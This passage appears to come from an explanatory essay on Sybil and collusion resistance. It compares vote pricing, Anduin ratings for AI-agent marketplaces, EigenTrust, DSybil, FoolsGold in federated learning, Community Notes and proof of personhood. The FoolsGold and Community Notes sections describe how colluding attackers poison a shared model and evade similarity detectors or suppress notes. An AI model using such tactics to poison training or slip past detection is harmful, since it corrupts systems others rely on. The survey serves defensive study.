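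This protection fails when voters share the cost. Suppose the vote stands at 2–2 and A's two supporters each buy one extra vote. A's chance rises from 50% to 80%, so each supporter gains 0.3 for a payment of 0.15. A rule that resists such groups must give each vote less effect as the group grows. At 600–400 with c = 0.1, the first rule always picks A, but the group-proof rule picks A only about 54% of the time. Wagman and Conitzer prove that with this cost and a majority at most twice the size of the minority, the group-proof rule picks the minority's choice at least 40% of the time as the number of voters grows.

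The cost also has to be large compared with what the attacker would gain from winning. If an account costs $1, c is 0.1 for someone who would gain $10, but 0.0001 for a company that would gain $10,000. To deter the company, even the first rule would have to leave the result partly to chance until one side led by 5,000 votes.

### Ratings backed by spending

In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use a cost that attackers already have to pay. They studied x402, a marketplace where AI agents buy online services, usually for about a cent per payment. Anyone can list a service there, open many buyer accounts and use them to pay themselves.

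To rate an unfamiliar provider for a buyer, Anduin looks for co-users, other buyers who have paid both that provider and one the buyer already uses. In one version, each co-user adds to the rating the smallest of three amounts: what the buyer paid the familiar provider, what the co-user paid the familiar provider, and what the co-user paid the unfamiliar one. If the buyer has paid the familiar provider $4, a co-user who paid $8 to each provider adds 4 to the rating, and one who paid $1 to each adds 1.

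An attacker can move money between its own accounts for little more than the transaction fees, but each fake buyer must also pay a provider the attacker doesn't own to count as a co-user. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who spends m dollars this way can't raise its rating above m, however many accounts it uses. The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses, and that no honest co-user has paid the attacker's service.

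They tested several rankings on 813 buyers who later tried a provider that was new to them. The table shows how often each ranking put that provider first, and how much an attacker would have to spend to rank high on all 813 buyers' lists. The Anduin figures are for the version in which first place cost the most.

| Ranking by | Correct first choice | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-ten place |
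|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Number of co-users | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Total spending by co-users at the provider | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Anduin | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

Anduin was about as accurate as counting co-users, and it raised the cost of first place 23-fold, to $8,259. That is still not much for a serious business, and an attacker may care about only one customer. First place on the largest buyer's list cost $291, though that buyer had spent $12,612. The attacker also gets the services it pays for, which may be useful to it.

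The test measured where buyers went next, not whether the service was good. Anduin also can't rate anything for a buyer with no payment history, and a new provider has no rating until a co-user tries it. A cap per dollar gives wealthy buyers more influence, including those who collude.

### Trust from outside the group

A system can instead require a group to earn trust from people outside it. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed such a method for file-sharing networks, where some participants send fake files. Each participant rates the others from its own downloads, and the software scales its positive ratings so that they add up to 1. Participant i's trust is then

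tᵢ = (1 − a) × (c₁ᵢt₁ + c₂ᵢt₂ + …) + a × pᵢ.

Here cⱼᵢ is the share of j's ratings that goes to i. A rating counts for more if it comes from a trusted participant. The operator reserves a share, a, of all trust for a few participants chosen in advance, and pᵢ is i's portion of that share.

Suppose a is 0.1 and a group of fake accounts gives high ratings only to its own members. If no honest participant rates them well, the group's total trust is zero. If honest participants give the group 1% of their ratings, its total trust is about 8%, or about eight times its share of those ratings. Both totals are the same whether the group has ten members or ten thousand, so the formula caps the group as a whole.

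In simulations where 40% of participants colluded to send fake files, EigenTrust cut the share of fake downloads from about 87% to about 10%. Much of that 10% came from honest participants' mistakes. The result depends on having some participants who are trusted in advance, because without them a colluding group could greatly raise its own trust scores.

Colluders can also divide the work. Some send only genuine files and pass the trust they earn to others who send fakes. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues (2007) report that EigenTrust performs poorly against an attack that combines two kinds of malicious participant.

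In *DSybil*, Yu, Shi and colleagues argue that links between people can't protect recommender systems, because so few honest users vote on any one item. Suppose each user has ten links and 1% of honest users vote on an item. An attacker who takes over 0.1% of honest accounts gains ten links from each, or as many links as there are honest voters. Even a very good link-based defence may admit one fake voter per link, which is enough to match the number of honest voters.

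DSybil relies on one user's own experience instead. For a user called Alice, it works as follows:

1. Give every account zero trust at the start.
2. If the accounts that voted for an item have enough trust between them, recommend it. If no item qualifies, pick one at random.
3. If Alice likes an item picked at random, divide a small fixed amount of trust among its voters who have none, then double the trust of everyone who voted for it.
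4. If Alice dislikes an item, halve the trust of everyone who voted for it.

A crowd of fake voters shrinks each honest voter's initial share of trust, but repeated doubling soon makes up for this. A share a million times smaller needs only about 20 more doublings. Yu and colleagues prove that the number of bad recommendations grows with the logarithm of the number of fake voters per item, and that no method can do better. Information loss under the Influence Limiter grows in much the same way.

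In tests on a year of data from the news site Digg, about 12% of DSybil's recommendations were bad when each item had up to 10 billion fake voters and an average of 1,239 honest ones. For a user who had used DSybil for a month before the attack, about 4% were bad.

The proof also covers accounts an attacker has bought or stolen, since it treats them as fakes. But DSybil only works if Alice gives regular feedback and some honest voters share her taste. Voters also earn no trust by voting for an item that already has enough trusted support. This stops fakes from earning trust by backing obvious favourites, but it also means honest voters take longer to earn trust.

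*Deliberative Curation*, the June 2026 protocol for shared knowledge bases, weights agents by combining EigenTrust with each agent's own record. But every newcomer gets a minimum weight, so a group can still gain influence by adding fake agents. If the minimum were 0.05 and a trusted agent had a weight of 1, 2,000 newcomers would match 100 trusted agents. *Deliberative Curation* recommends limiting new registrations or charging a fee to whoever runs the agents.

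In simulations with 100 agents, 82.6% of the entries the protocol accepted were good, compared with 79.1% under a majority vote. When only a quarter of the agents were honest, the figures were 80.7% and 74.0%. Hiding votes until everyone had voted helped more than weighting them by reputation. The number of agents stayed fixed, so these results don't show what would happen if an attacker registered thousands of them.

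### Discounting contributions that look alike

Another approach treats similarity as a sign of collusion. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) studied federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and send a server only their proposed changes to the model.

In one example, ten honest devices each had images of a different handwritten digit, and attackers had images of 1s labeled as 7s. With one attacker, the shared model misread 35.9% of 1s as 7s. With two, it misread 96.2%, while its accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. The attackers were just two of the twelve devices, but only one honest device had any 1s, so attackers outnumbered honest devices two to one on that digit.

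FoolsGold, a defence by Fung and colleagues, adds up each device's past changes and compares the directions of the totals. A similarity of 1 means two totals have the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. Each device's weight starts at 1 minus its highest similarity to any other device, and a final step pushes the weights towards 0 or 1.

Suppose two attackers have a similarity of 0.98 to each other, and an honest device has a similarity of 0.4 to one of them. FoolsGold starts each attacker's weight at 0.02 and ends with it at 0. The honest device's weight would start at 0.6, but FoolsGold raises it to about 0.84 because the attacker resembles the other attacker much more closely than it resembles the honest device. The final step restores the honest device's full weight.

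This method doesn't need an estimate of the number of attackers, and more attackers give it more evidence. In one test it stopped 990 fake devices in a system with only ten honest ones. It performed worst against a lone attacker, who has no other attacker to resemble, so Fung and colleagues suggest combining it with a filter for outliers.

Colluders can escape by varying what they send. For example, one can add random noise to its change while its partner subtracts the same noise, so the two changes look different but the noise cancels out when the server adds them. FoolsGold can counter this by comparing only the parameters that matter most to the model's answers.

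Colluders are harder to stop when they measure their own similarity and send harmful changes only when it is low. In *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, the same researchers tested this tactic with two attackers, and FoolsGold caught them only if they let their similarity rise above about 0.27. Staying below that level means attacking less often, so more attackers are needed. If each sends harmful changes a quarter of the time, it takes four to match one who sends them every time. Fung and colleagues concede that enough attackers can get past the defence this way, and needing more of them is little obstacle to someone who can open accounts for free.

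FoolsGold can also penalise honest devices that resemble others. In a test on network-intrusion data with a single attacker, it treated an honest device as colluding with the attacker and reduced its influence. Honest devices also appeared to collude when the software compared too few parameters. In other tests, honest devices with the same mix of data still differed enough by chance to keep their influence. The risk is probably greater for ratings or short factual claims, where honest people may give identical answers. A similarity rule would discount two witnesses who independently report the same fact, even though their agreement should strengthen the case for it.

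### Agreement between people who usually disagree

X's Community Notes lets users add notes to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. It gives more credit to agreement that crosses the usual divisions. As *Gaming Consensus* (2026) explains, the software learns from past ratings which users tend to agree, using a technique from film recommendation. It predicts a user's rating of a note as

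μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n,

where μ is a general average and i_u measures how generous the user is. The user's position on the main line of disagreement is f_u, and the note's is f_n. The remaining number, i_n, is the note's helpfulness once the software has accounted for everything else. According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the basic rule publishes a note if i_n is above 0.4 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5.

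In the simplified example below, μ is 0.3, every i_u is 0, and users belong to two opposing groups with positions of +1 and −1. A rating is 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Group +1 | 900 raters, 90% say helpful | 500 raters, 80% say helpful |
| Group −1 | 100 raters, 10% say helpful | 500 raters, 80% say helpful |
| All raters who say helpful | 82% | 80% |
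| Position (f_n) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Helpfulness (i_n) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Published | No | Yes |

Note A has more support overall, but that support is one-sided. If another 9,000 accounts joined group +1 and rated the same way, the note's overall support would rise to 89%, but its helpfulness would stay at 0.2. An attacker who wants to publish a note therefore needs accounts that the software places on both sides. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research showing that accounts can fake agreement between opposing groups by choosing their earlier ratings carefully.

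Blocking a note is easier. If an eighth of the raters in each group coordinate to reject Note B, its support falls from 80% to 70% and its helpfulness falls to 0.4, so it no longer qualifies. In simulations cited in *Needs More Ratings*, a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes. The real system may be harder to attack, because X also looks for groups of accounts that rate together and holds some notes back to collect more ratings. *Gaming Consensus* leaves these defences out of its analysis.

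Holding notes back makes them less useful, since a correction helps most while people are still sharing the post. In late 2025, X added a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings after the main one has evaluated them. *Needs More Ratings* instead proposes publishing a note once its ratings match evidence that the system has accepted before. But faster publication can give a small group more influence, because it makes up a larger share of the raters when there are few of them.

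Honest disagreement can also block an accurate note. Contributors disproportionately rate and flag content they disagree with, so one side may never approve a true note that embarrasses it. The scoring method also lacks a proof of what it guarantees.

### One account per person

Proof of personhood means checking that each account belongs to a different person, for example by asking for a passport. If the check works, a cap per account becomes a cap per person, and someone with fifty accounts is left with one. This check would stop most of the fake accounts described so far, but Yu and colleagues warn that such checks raise privacy concerns and drive users away.

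It wouldn't stop an operator from paying real people to take part or stealing their accounts. It also wouldn't affect people who join a campaign because they believe in it, like the music fans who coordinated their playlists. Ramji and colleagues add that rules for human identity fit AI agents poorly, and that knowing who runs a service doesn't show whether the service is good.

### Groups that agree because they are right

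Suppose twenty new accounts report on the same day that a dietary supplement damages the liver. A competitor may have paid for the reports, or twenty people may have fallen ill. If the paid accounts write what real patients would write, no formula that uses only the reports can distinguish the two cases.

Each remedy therefore relies on other evidence, which honest patients may lack. They may have spent little money on the platform and have no links to trusted users. If they describe the same symptoms, a similarity rule will discount their reports. If they all come from one community, a rule that requires agreement across groups will hold back their reports until people who have never taken the supplement agree.

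A reputation system can reduce the influence of people who are right before the majority is. In *Deliberative Curation*, for example, an agent gains reputation when its vote matches the final decision and loses it when it doesn't, even if the agent was right. The protocol partly corrects for this by penalising agents that approved an entry if a later dispute removes it. For the supplement, blood tests or a laboratory analysis could serve the same purpose as the later dispute by showing whether the twenty accounts were right, even if nobody found out who ran them.
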